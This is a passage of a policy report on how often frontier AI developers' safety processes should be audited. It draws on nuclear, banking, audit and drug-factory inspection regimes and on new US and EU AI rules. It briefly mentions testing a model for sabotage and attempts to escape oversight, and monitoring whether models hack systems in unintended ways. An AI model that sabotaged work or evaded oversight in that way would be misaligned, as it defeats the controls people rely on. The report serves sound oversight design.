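| | Nuclear plants | Banks | Company auditors | Medicine factories |
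|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Inspection findings and operating data | Size, finances and management | Number of public-company clients, then the risk of each audit | Products, past record, time since last inspection |
| Longest interval | Three years for some team inspections | 18 months | Three years | No legal limit |
| What shortens it | A poor finding or indicator | Growth, a poor rating, a new owner | Passing 100 clients | A higher risk score |
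| What is never dropped | The baseline programme | A full on-site examination in each cycle | An inspection of every firm with public-company clients | Nothing at any particular site |
| After a bad result | Extra inspections, up to a shutdown | Required repairs, then legal orders | 12 months to repair, then publication | Warnings, blocked imports |

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carries out the same baseline inspections at every operating plant, however good its record, and adds more where it finds problems. It assigns a colour to each inspection finding and to each indicator that plants report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The colours run from green, for very low safety significance, through white and yellow to red.

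Two resident inspectors work at each nuclear plant all year, and specialist teams visit at intervals. In March 2026, the NRC's commissioners set a three-year interval for two important team inspections, one of engineering work and the other of whether the plant finds and fixes its own problems. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) also cuts two people from the second team and narrows its work to the plant's repair programme.

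The NRC's staff had proposed a yearly engineering inspection. This would have cut engineering inspections from 280 hours a year to 175, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The commissioners kept the 175-hour inspection but scheduled it every three years, which the NRC calculates as about 58 hours a year. That is 79% less than the original 280. The chairman reasoned that inspectors could sample engineering work during other visits.

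The square-root rule for audit intervals justifies tripling an interval that was already right only if the expected harm from undetected faults has fallen to a ninth of its former level. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives a looser justification, citing clear improvement in plants' performance since 2000 and inspections that used many hours but produced very few findings. Few findings could mean that an inspection is unnecessary, or that plants take care because they expect it. The commissioners were also under political pressure, because a presidential order of May 2025 had directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor operators. The longer interval is therefore weak evidence that yearly inspections were too frequent.

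A white, yellow or red result leads to supplementary inspections, which become larger as results get worse. Inspectors look for the cause of the problem and check the repair, and in the worst cases the NRC can keep a reactor shut. Good results do not exempt a plant from the baseline programme, though the recent changes reduce the programme's inspection hours by 38%.

The NRC can increase inspections again if it sees a significant decline in safety, but inspectors will now spend less time looking for a decline and will document fewer of the minor findings that might have been its first sign. The agency plans to review the new engineering inspection after 24 months. Each plant has this inspection every three years, so if the visits are evenly spread, a third of the plants will not have had one by then.

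The NRC is also giving up its lead role in security drills, in which a mock attack force tries to get past a plant's guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the plants will lead the drills while the NRC observes. A developer that tests its defences by trying to copy dummy model weights must also decide who leads the exercise. If the security team does, the auditors should at least choose the day and the method of attack, so that the team can't arrange an easy test.

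### Banks

Bank examiners rate a bank's capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can meet withdrawals), and sensitivity to market changes. They rate each from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank an overall rating on the same scale. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) reports that the agencies use these ratings for more than 8,500 institutions and have proposed the first overhaul of the system in 30 years, to focus it on material financial risk.

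Since 1991, US law has required a full on-site examination of most banks at least every 12 months, and every 18 months for small banks in good condition. The definition of "small" has changed a great deal:

| Date of the change | Size limit for the 18-month cycle (total assets) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | $100 million |
| 2016 | $1 billion |
| 2018 | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $6 billion |

The limit was already $500 million before the 2016 change. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Finalize Extended Exam Cycle for Small Banks* (2016) estimated that the change would make 611 institutions eligible for the longer cycle. In 2018, the agencies predicted that the longer cycle would not appreciably increase these banks' risk of failure (ABA Banking Journal, 2018). Congress then doubled the limit in the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), and the agencies issued the matching rule in September. The Federal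 Reserve presents the longer cycle as a way to save low-risk banks time and resources in *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

Being small is not enough to qualify. Under the rules of the OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks), a bank must meet all of these conditions:

- Its overall rating and its management rating are both 1 or 2.
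- It is well capitalised.
- It is not under a formal enforcement order or proceeding.
- It has not changed hands in the past 12 months.

A bank that fails any of these criteria goes back to the 12-month cycle, so strong finances can't compensate for bad management as they could in a weighted sum. The OCC can also examine any bank more often if it sees a need.

Bank examiners can leave out some topics, but they must still carry out the examination. In January 2026, the OCC (2025) dropped all the examination activities that its own policies had required for community banks, but kept the full on-site examination in every cycle. Between examinations, the agencies monitor banks from their offices.

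When examiners find a problem, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's management must fix. If management does not fix it, the agency can issue a legal order. In 2026, the OCC and the FDIC, the deposit insurer, adopted a rule that makes such findings harder to issue. Consumer Finance Monitor explains that examiners will have to connect a finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, whereas previously a deficient policy or procedure could be enough. The Federal Reserve has not adopted the rule.

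The new rule should discourage examiners from collecting trivial findings, but a developer that copied it too literally would miss important ones. For example, the invented developer's unrehearsed incident-response plan is a procedural deficiency that has caused no losses. The auditors can still explain how the plan might fail during a theft of model weights, and that should be enough for a serious finding.

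### Company auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the US. Under the U.S. Code, it inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if the firm audits 100 or fewer. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) reports that 11 firms were on the yearly schedule at the end of 2020.

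The number of clients indicates how many investors a firm's mistakes could hurt, but not how likely the mistakes are. The cutoff also creates an odd jump, because a firm with 101 clients is inspected three times as often as one with 100. A small firm that does poor work could wait three years for its next scheduled inspection, though the PCAOB can order a special one. The advantage of the rule is that a firm's client count is hard to dispute.

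Inspectors use judgement when choosing which of a firm's audits to examine. PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors choose most audits because they seem likely to contain serious errors, based on signs such as economic trends, the audit partner involved and past inspection results. They choose the rest at random so that a firm can't predict them. The firm has no say in either choice. Inspectors also review the firm's quality-control system, meaning how it trains and pays partners, accepts clients and checks its own work.

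In a statement on the 2021 budget, a PCAOB board member said these inspections covered 50 to 55 audits a year at each of the Big Four, less than 10% of each firm's public-company audits. Even if inspectors picked 10% at random every year, a given client's audit would have a 59% chance of going uninspected for five years in a row.

PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* gives audit firms 12 months to address criticisms of their quality control. The criticisms stay confidential unless the firm fails to address them to the PCAOB's satisfaction by then. Serious faults in individual audits go into the public part of the inspection report straight away, without the client's name. A developer could use the same incentive with a shorter deadline. For example, the audit committee could give the isolation team 60 days to close a serious finding. If the team missed the deadline, the finding and the manager's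 explanation would go to the full board.

CFO Dive reports that the PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362 million, down 9.4%, though the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* expects the required yearly and three-yearly inspections to continue. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), the PCAOB's chairman wants inspectors to choose audits by using the firms' own assessments to identify risky clients, and thinks this could let them inspect more audits. In August, the PCAOB (2026) published staff papers on the idea but had not adopted them.

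The firms know their clients better than the inspectors can. But a firm that rates a badly run audit as low-risk could steer inspectors away from it, just as the invented developer's security team could by overrating its access controls. If the PCAOB uses these assessments, its random inspections will become more important, because they will show whether the audits that firms rate as low-risk really are.

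### Medicine factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies most heavily on a risk score. Until 2012, it had to inspect medicine factories in the US every two years but had no fixed interval for foreign ones. Congress then replaced this with a single schedule based on risk.

The FDA's model ranks factories using factors such as the type of factory, the risks of the medicines it makes, how many patients take them, recalls and complaints, past inspections, and the time since the last inspection. Inspectors start at the top of the list and work down as far as staffing allows. A recall or a poor report from a foreign regulator can move a factory up the list, and an application to sell a new medicine may lead to a separate inspection.

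The law sets no maximum interval between inspections. A long gap raises a factory's score but does not guarantee an inspection. Similarly, in the invented developer's weighted sum, the longest possible gap adds only 2 points out of 10, so a process that scores low on everything else could go unaudited indefinitely.

When inspectors find serious problems at a site, the FDA can send a public warning letter, refuse to approve new medicines made there, or stop the site's products at the border. It inspects again before lifting the restrictions. These powers make a bad inspection expensive even for a factory in another country.

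### How the schedules have failed

The FDA's most basic failure was that it lacked a reliable list of sites. In 2007, GAO found that one FDA database contained about 3,000 foreign medicine factories and another about 6,800. Even using the shorter list, GAO calculated that the FDA would need more than 13 years to inspect each factory once at the rate at the time. A risk model can't rank a factory that is missing from the list, and ranking a factory is of little use if inspectors will never reach it.

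Progress was slow. In 2016, GAO reported that the share of foreign factories that might never have had an FDA inspection had fallen from 64% in 2010 to 33%, which still left almost 1,000 of about 3,000. Then the pandemic stopped most travel, and the FDA carried out only three foreign inspections between March and October 2020. A schedule therefore needs a plan for catching up after a long interruption. For example, the invented developer should decide in advance which audits it would do first if a major incident made it miss three months of audits.

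In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. A 2004 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it considered the operator a good performer. The favourable rating therefore made the NRC less likely to discover that the rating was wrong.

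The NRC also let the plant postpone an inspection. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to wait until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they agreed in large part to limit the owner's costs. Davis-Besse also makes one of the 2026 changes look risky. The plant's staff had seen acid deposits for years without dealing with the cause, and the team inspection that examines how plants deal with known problems is one of the two that will now happen only every three years.

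More frequent examinations would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. It was far too large to qualify for the 18-month cycle, and examiners supervised it throughout the year. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners rated its overall condition satisfactory until 2022. They had found many of the weaknesses but did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough.

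The bank's supervision was also based on old data. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, but the Federal Reserve used average assets over four quarters to decide when a bank should move to its more demanding supervisory group. By the time the bank moved and a new team had got to know it, the risks had grown. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it scored its isolation process using its agents' average abilities over a year. It should base the score on the most capable model its agents use now.

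The PCAOB has had trouble publishing inspection reports on time. CPA Practice Advisor (2021) counted 344 reports in 2011 but only 46 in 2020. The 2011 number was unusually high because the PCAOB was clearing a backlog, and fewer reports do not necessarily mean fewer inspections. Still, late reports delay investors, who can't act on a report until it is issued, and firms, whose 12 months to fix problems begin only then.

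The PCAOB's choice of which audits to inspect has also leaked. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG helped the firm learn which audits inspectors were about to examine, and KPMG staff then revised the files for some of those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, fined the firm $50 million in 2019. The invented developer's random checks could leak in the same way. Only the auditors should know the result of the draw before they arrive, and an auditor who transfers to an engineering team should not take the next quarter's audit plan with them.

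Good inspection results can also be hard to interpret. In 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in six of the 64 PwC audits they examined (about 9%), according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* reports that deficiencies across the six largest firms fell 13% from the year before, and attributes the fall to the profession's efforts to improve. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests instead that inspectors may be under pressure to be lenient with the biggest firms.

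The published totals aren't enough to settle that disagreement. The firms may have done better audits, or the inspectors may have chosen easier ones or applied a lower standard. Even in a random sample, six out of 64 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 19%. To find out, a separate team could inspect some of the same audits again without knowing the first result. The invented developer could do the same with one or two old audits whenever it changes its chief audit executive or its definition of a serious finding.

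### What a developer can copy

In three of the four schedules, a low score makes inspections less frequent or less thorough but never cancels them. Under the fourth, the FDA's, no inspection is guaranteed, and sites can go years without one. This supports the invented developer's 24-month limit on the time between audits.

The bank rules suggest an improvement to that limit. A process could have to earn its 24-month interval by meeting every one of these conditions:

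- Auditors have examined it at least once, and the latest audit found no serious fault.
- No serious finding from an earlier audit is past its due date.
- The same manager has run it for at least 12 months.
- Nothing it protects against has become much more dangerous since the last audit.

Incident response would not qualify, because nobody has audited it yet. If its first audit finds a serious fault, which is likely, it would move to a 12-month interval and need 80 auditor-days a year instead of 40. The five processes without fixed dates would then share 385 days instead of 425, and their intervals would lengthen by a factor of 1.61 instead of 1.46. Isolation and capability evaluation would be audited every 9.7 months instead of every 8.8. The board might accept that for a year or two, until incident response has a clean audit.

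Inspectors also monitor between major visits. The NRC has resident inspectors at each plant, and bank examiners monitor from their offices. The invented developer uses automated checks and ten-day random checks for this purpose. These checks are useful only if a bad result can change the date of the next full audit, as a white finding does at a nuclear plant.

### What does not transfer

These schedules rely on comparisons between similar sites, but the invented developer's eight processes are too different to compare in this way. The NRC oversees more than 90 reactors with similar designs, and bank examiners can compare a bank's bad loans with those at hundreds of banks of similar size. If half of all small banks develop a certain weakness, examiners can look for it in the rest.

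The regulators also have longer records than AI developers do. The NRC justified its lighter schedule with 25 years of data from one inspection system, but those data did not settle how often engineers should visit. A developer that lengthened its audit intervals after two quiet years would have far less evidence, and most of it would concern models it no longer uses.

Legal power makes a larger difference than either. The NRC can keep a reactor shut, a bank regulator can order a bank to raise capital, and the FDA can block imports. Internal auditors can only report what they find, unless the board gives them more authority in advance. The invented developer's board could let the chief audit executive pause an agent evaluation for two days without asking the head of research. This power would still be much weaker than an NRC order, because the board could withdraw it whenever it became inconvenient.

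Auditors may also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from external assessors who do poor work. The government would have final approval over its standards. The PCAOB's history suggests that such a body would need a secure budget, strict secrecy about its inspection plans, and someone to check its results.

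The intervals between audits transfer least well to frontier AI. A bank's business can change quickly, as Silicon Valley Bank's did, but examiners expect most small banks to look much the same after 18 months. A nuclear plant needs the NRC's permission for many important changes to its reactor. A frontier developer can replace the model, the tools and the test environment in one quarter without outside permission. At one model every 110 days, it would release about five models in an 18-month audit cycle and ten in a three-year one. By the end of either cycle, a low-risk rating given at the start would be weak evidence about the current process.

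## Audit intervals set by law and agreement

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers at a fixed interval. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York require transparency and incident reports from large developers, but not a yearly independent audit. Most other rules either call for developers to review their own work or don't set an audit interval.

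| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | How often | From | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Independent audit of compliance, with an assessment of internal controls | Yearly | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Developer's own review of its framework | Yearly | 2028 | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | 2027 | Law |
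| California SB 53 | Large developers | Own framework review; summaries of risk from internal use | Yearly; every three months or another reasonable schedule | 1 January 2026 | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Own framework review | Yearly | 1 January 2027 | Law |
| California SB 813 | Developers that want a certificate | Certification by an approved private body | Set by each body | Not applicable | Bill from 2025 |
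| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state | No audit interval | Not applicable | Bill from 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Own assessment of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner after certain changes | August 2025 | Voluntary, but supports binding duties |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Checks of controls by an internal team and an external assessor | No interval | 29 September 2026 | None |
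| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large developers, defined differently | Independent audit of compliance with the framework | Yearly | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Bill |

The three state laws define a large developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

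Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and report on each new model it releases. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The enacted law kept these terms unchanged from the engrossed bill, the version that passed the first chamber.

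This is mainly a compliance audit. A developer that set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability far too high could still pass if it tested every model against it. The assessment of internal controls may go further, because an auditor can hardly assess incident response in detail without asking whether anyone has rehearsed it.

If the invented developer counts as large, the audit would involve all eight of its units. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, release decisions, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and risks from internal use. The developer's current framework omits monitoring of internal use, so the developer would have to add this by 2028. The staff channel is not one of the ten topics, so the auditor would examine it only because the developer promised it in its own framework, which the Act requires the developer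 to follow.

A developer must hire an auditor "annually", but the audit provisions set no deadline for the report and no maximum gap between audits. If "annually" means once in each calendar year, a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, almost two years later. The chief audit executive should schedule the audit for the same month each year.

January would be a poor time for the first audit under the Illinois law. The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor that month would find no record of compliance with the law. Records kept for California's similar law could partly substitute.

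The revenue test also delays audits of fast-growing companies. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and would not have to hire an auditor until the start of April. By then it might have trained several models as capable as those of its larger rivals.

The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it may forbid copying or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit plan should therefore reserve staff time for supervised visits and redactions as well as interviews.

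Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill lists a missed audit as a violation, along with a developer's failure to follow its own framework. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a first penalty might cost no more than a moderate-assurance audit. For a large developer, bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply.

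Each quarter, a large developer sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it explains the choice in writing. These summaries are not audits. The Act sets no separate start date for them, so a cautious developer would begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

At the invented developer, these summaries could use the same information as the quarterly revision of the audit plan. They cannot replace the trigger that requires new risk scores before wider internal use of a stronger model, because a model could be used internally for weeks between summaries. If a period of internal use started at a random time and lasted six weeks, the minimum reported for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it would have a 54% chance of falling entirely between two quarterly summaries.

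### Yearly reviews without an outside auditor

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and predicts that they will work as a national standard in practice. The yearly audit is the main exception. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the developer can comply by reporting that none did.

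California and New York law therefore adds little to the external audit schedule. The risk team should do the yearly framework review, because internal audit would otherwise have to audit its own work later. Internal audit can help by finishing audits of the most relevant processes a month or two before the review, so that the findings are recent.

Two California bills from 2025 concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Each body would propose how long its certificates last and which model updates require a new one. This could match the interval to the pace of change better than a fixed date does, but bodies competing for clients might be tempted to offer certificates that last too long. AB 1405 would require AI auditors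 to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditor misconduct. Neither bill had created a yearly audit duty by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins found nothing comparable to the Illinois audit in California law.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is closer to a risk-based plan. After putting a model on the market, a company that signs the code assesses every 12 months whether its framework is adequate and whether staff are following it. It has to do so sooner if it has good reason to think that either is no longer true, for example after a serious incident or near miss. Signatories also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

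Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whoever is responsible for assurance tells the board, or another independent body, whether the company's methods of assessing and reducing these risks are adequate. The Code suggests a chief audit executive for this role, supported by an internal audit function and, where appropriate, by outside assessors. The Code sets no interval for their work, so a signatory can base its audit plan on risk.

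Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the Code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

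1. The company's internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including whether they could hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

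These layers resemble the Three Lines Model, but the second has an important gap. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to "empower an internal team", which does not require the team to be independent of the engineers whose controls it checks. A company could give the job to people who report to the head of research.

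None of the four layers includes an audit interval. A signatory that had one external assessment every five years would not clearly break its commitment. The assessor also checks whether controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control could pass if it worked as the company meant it to.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it has no penalties or supervising agency, sets no standards for auditors and does not require companies to publish their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could set an audit interval later. The Accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's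 risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The board committee is the most useful part of the Accord for the invented developer. If the company signed, the committee could fill the gap by setting a maximum interval of 12 months between external assessments and requiring the internal team to report to it directly.

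### The federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require yearly independent audits nationwide. It would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need an audit under this bill but not under the Illinois law. Covering such companies makes sense for safety, because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

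The yearly audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework. A licensed verifier would also assess the frameworks, governance and risk reduction of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The verifier would judge adequacy, which the bill defines as enough risk reduction for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk.

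A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a good reason to report serious faults, though it may encourage long lists of minor recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill partly because the bill does not fix technical standards in law, so verifiers can change their methods as models change.

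An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have required audits every six months. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override state law only for three specific functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

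The invented developer should not yet reserve audit time for the FRONTIER Act, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill's plan for third-party reviews. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects the committee's chairman to change. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called the shape of the new majority's work on AI "as yet unclear".

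If Congress passes something similar, developers might not need two audits. The Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency management agency to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits and incident reports. A developer could then choose to comply with a designated rule instead, and breaking that rule would count as breaking the Illinois law. The Accord would not qualify, because it does not require incident reports.

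### The argument over a fixed yearly audit

A fixed yearly audit guarantees that an outsider examines every large developer, including one that expects a bad result. The FDA's schedule for inspecting drug factories gives no such guarantee. Yearly reports also let readers see whether a company has fixed last year's faults and compare it with its rivals, though only roughly, because developers have different frameworks and redact different passages. Steady demand for audits should also encourage auditing firms to train people in a field where few are qualified.

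Using the same interval for everything is also less wasteful than it seems. At the desired intervals, the invented developer's audits and the harm from undetected faults total the equivalent of 1,440 auditor-days a year. Auditing all eight units once a year would take 600 auditor-days and leave harm equivalent to another 1,050, for a total of 1,650, or 15% more.

The main objection to yearly audits is that their findings age too quickly. Suppose the auditors deliver their report two months after testing the controls, and the company publishes it a month later. The findings are then three months old on publication and 15 months old when the next report comes out. If a process had no serious faults when tested and develops two a year on average, the chance that it still has none is 61% on publication and 8% when the next report comes out. For a process that develops one every ten years on average,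 the chance falls only from 98% to 88%. A yearly audit therefore suits the rules on who may approve a release much better than it suits the isolation of agents.

The legal audit also takes staff time that may be needed for riskier work. The invented developer's evaluation team can spend at most 5% of its time on audits, which is 110 days a year. If the legal audit takes 40 of those days, 70 remain, so the 100-day internal audit of capability evaluation could happen only every 17 months instead of every 11. Managers may also treat a clean legal audit as a reason to refuse other audits.

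Halving the legal interval would make the staffing problem worse. If an audit of the whole company takes four months and there are two a year, outside auditors would be working there for eight months of the year.

The better design is a yearly minimum with triggers for earlier checks, as in the EU Code. The auditor can check compliance with the whole framework every year but test only the riskiest processes in depth. The Illinois law seems to allow this, since it requires the audit to follow accepted standards but does not require equal effort on every topic. Internal audit can then cover fast-changing processes between the yearly audits, and review other processes less often to leave time for the audit the law requires.

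### One audit for several rules

A developer can design one audit around the strictest version of each requirement. If it arranged a separate audit for each rule, it would have to answer the same questions several times.

| Requirement | Strictest version | What the invented developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Illinois and the FRONTIER Act: no financial interest in either direction | Hire a firm that has no stake in the company |
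| Interval | EU Code: 12 months, or sooner after certain changes | Test every April and May; carry out a narrow review after a trigger |
| Scope | Illinois: compliance and internal controls; EU Code: adequacy as well | Ask the auditor for a separate opinion on adequacy |
| Reporting | Illinois: a redacted copy for the state and the public; Accord: reports to a board committee | Give the committee the full report and publish the redacted copy |

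The audit firm could deliver its report in July, and the developer could publish the redacted copy in August. The risk team could then use the findings in a single September framework review that meets the yearly deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. The same review could serve as the EU assessment if September falls within that assessment's 12-month limit.

Suppose three reviews would each take the evaluation team 40 days, 20 of which would go into the same interviews and records. Doing that shared work once would reduce the total from 120 days to 80.

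The auditor should still state a separate conclusion for each rule, because a developer might comply with the Illinois law but fail the EU's test of adequacy. The developer also remains responsible for the framework reviews, even when they rely on the auditor's evidence. If a single firm does all the work, the developer's internal audit team should retest a small sample of it, and the developer should consider changing firms every few years.

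Differences in definitions can also leave gaps. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so one risk assessment can serve both. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident in Illinois only if it leads to death or injury, whereas any theft would count under the FRONTIER Act. The invented developer should record every theft and every loss of control, and let the auditor decide afterwards which rules apply to each.

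## What frontier developers do now

Illinois will not require yearly audits until 2028, so for now developers mostly decide who checks their safety processes and when. Anthropic has published a timetable for reports and reviews. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study parts of its safety work from inside the company.

Less is public about the other large American developers. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, with its promises of internal and external checks, but Microsoft did not. Meta has also used outside testers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's model Muse Spark, but that assessment tested the model for sabotage and attempts to escape oversight and did not audit a process.

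| Company | Internal checks | Outside checks | Interval or trigger | Published audit plan ranked by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reviews of how it carries out its framework | Compliance reviews; reviews of some risk reports; embedded staff from Accenture | Risk reports every three to six months; compliance reviews about yearly; extra analyses for some new models | None in its framework |
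| OpenAI | Promised in the Accord | Tests before releases; four embedded pilots | Model releases, for the tests | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Promised in the Accord by Google | Promised in the Accord by Google | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Promised in the Accord | Tests of Muse Spark; more promised in the Accord | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Promised in the Accord | Promised in the Accord | Unclear | Unclear |

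A company marked "unclear" may still have an audit plan. A careful company might keep its plan private because a thief could use it to find controls that nobody has tested recently.

### Internal audit in twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the text behind it, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

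Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit involvement. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

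| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance, including audit | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent good methods of analysing AI risk. If so, a company has less excuse for lacking an internal audit function than for having poor estimates of catastrophic risk.

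A zero means only that the framework makes no commitment on the point. The company may have an internal audit team that its framework never mentions, and a company with a good score may not do what it promised. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and that their scoring is subjective. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their benchmark is a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, so the scores partly measure agreement with his approach.

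The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent but broader comparison. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and got a failing grade. These grades cover safety practice in general, so they are a poor guide to whether a company audits its processes.

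### Anthropic's timetable

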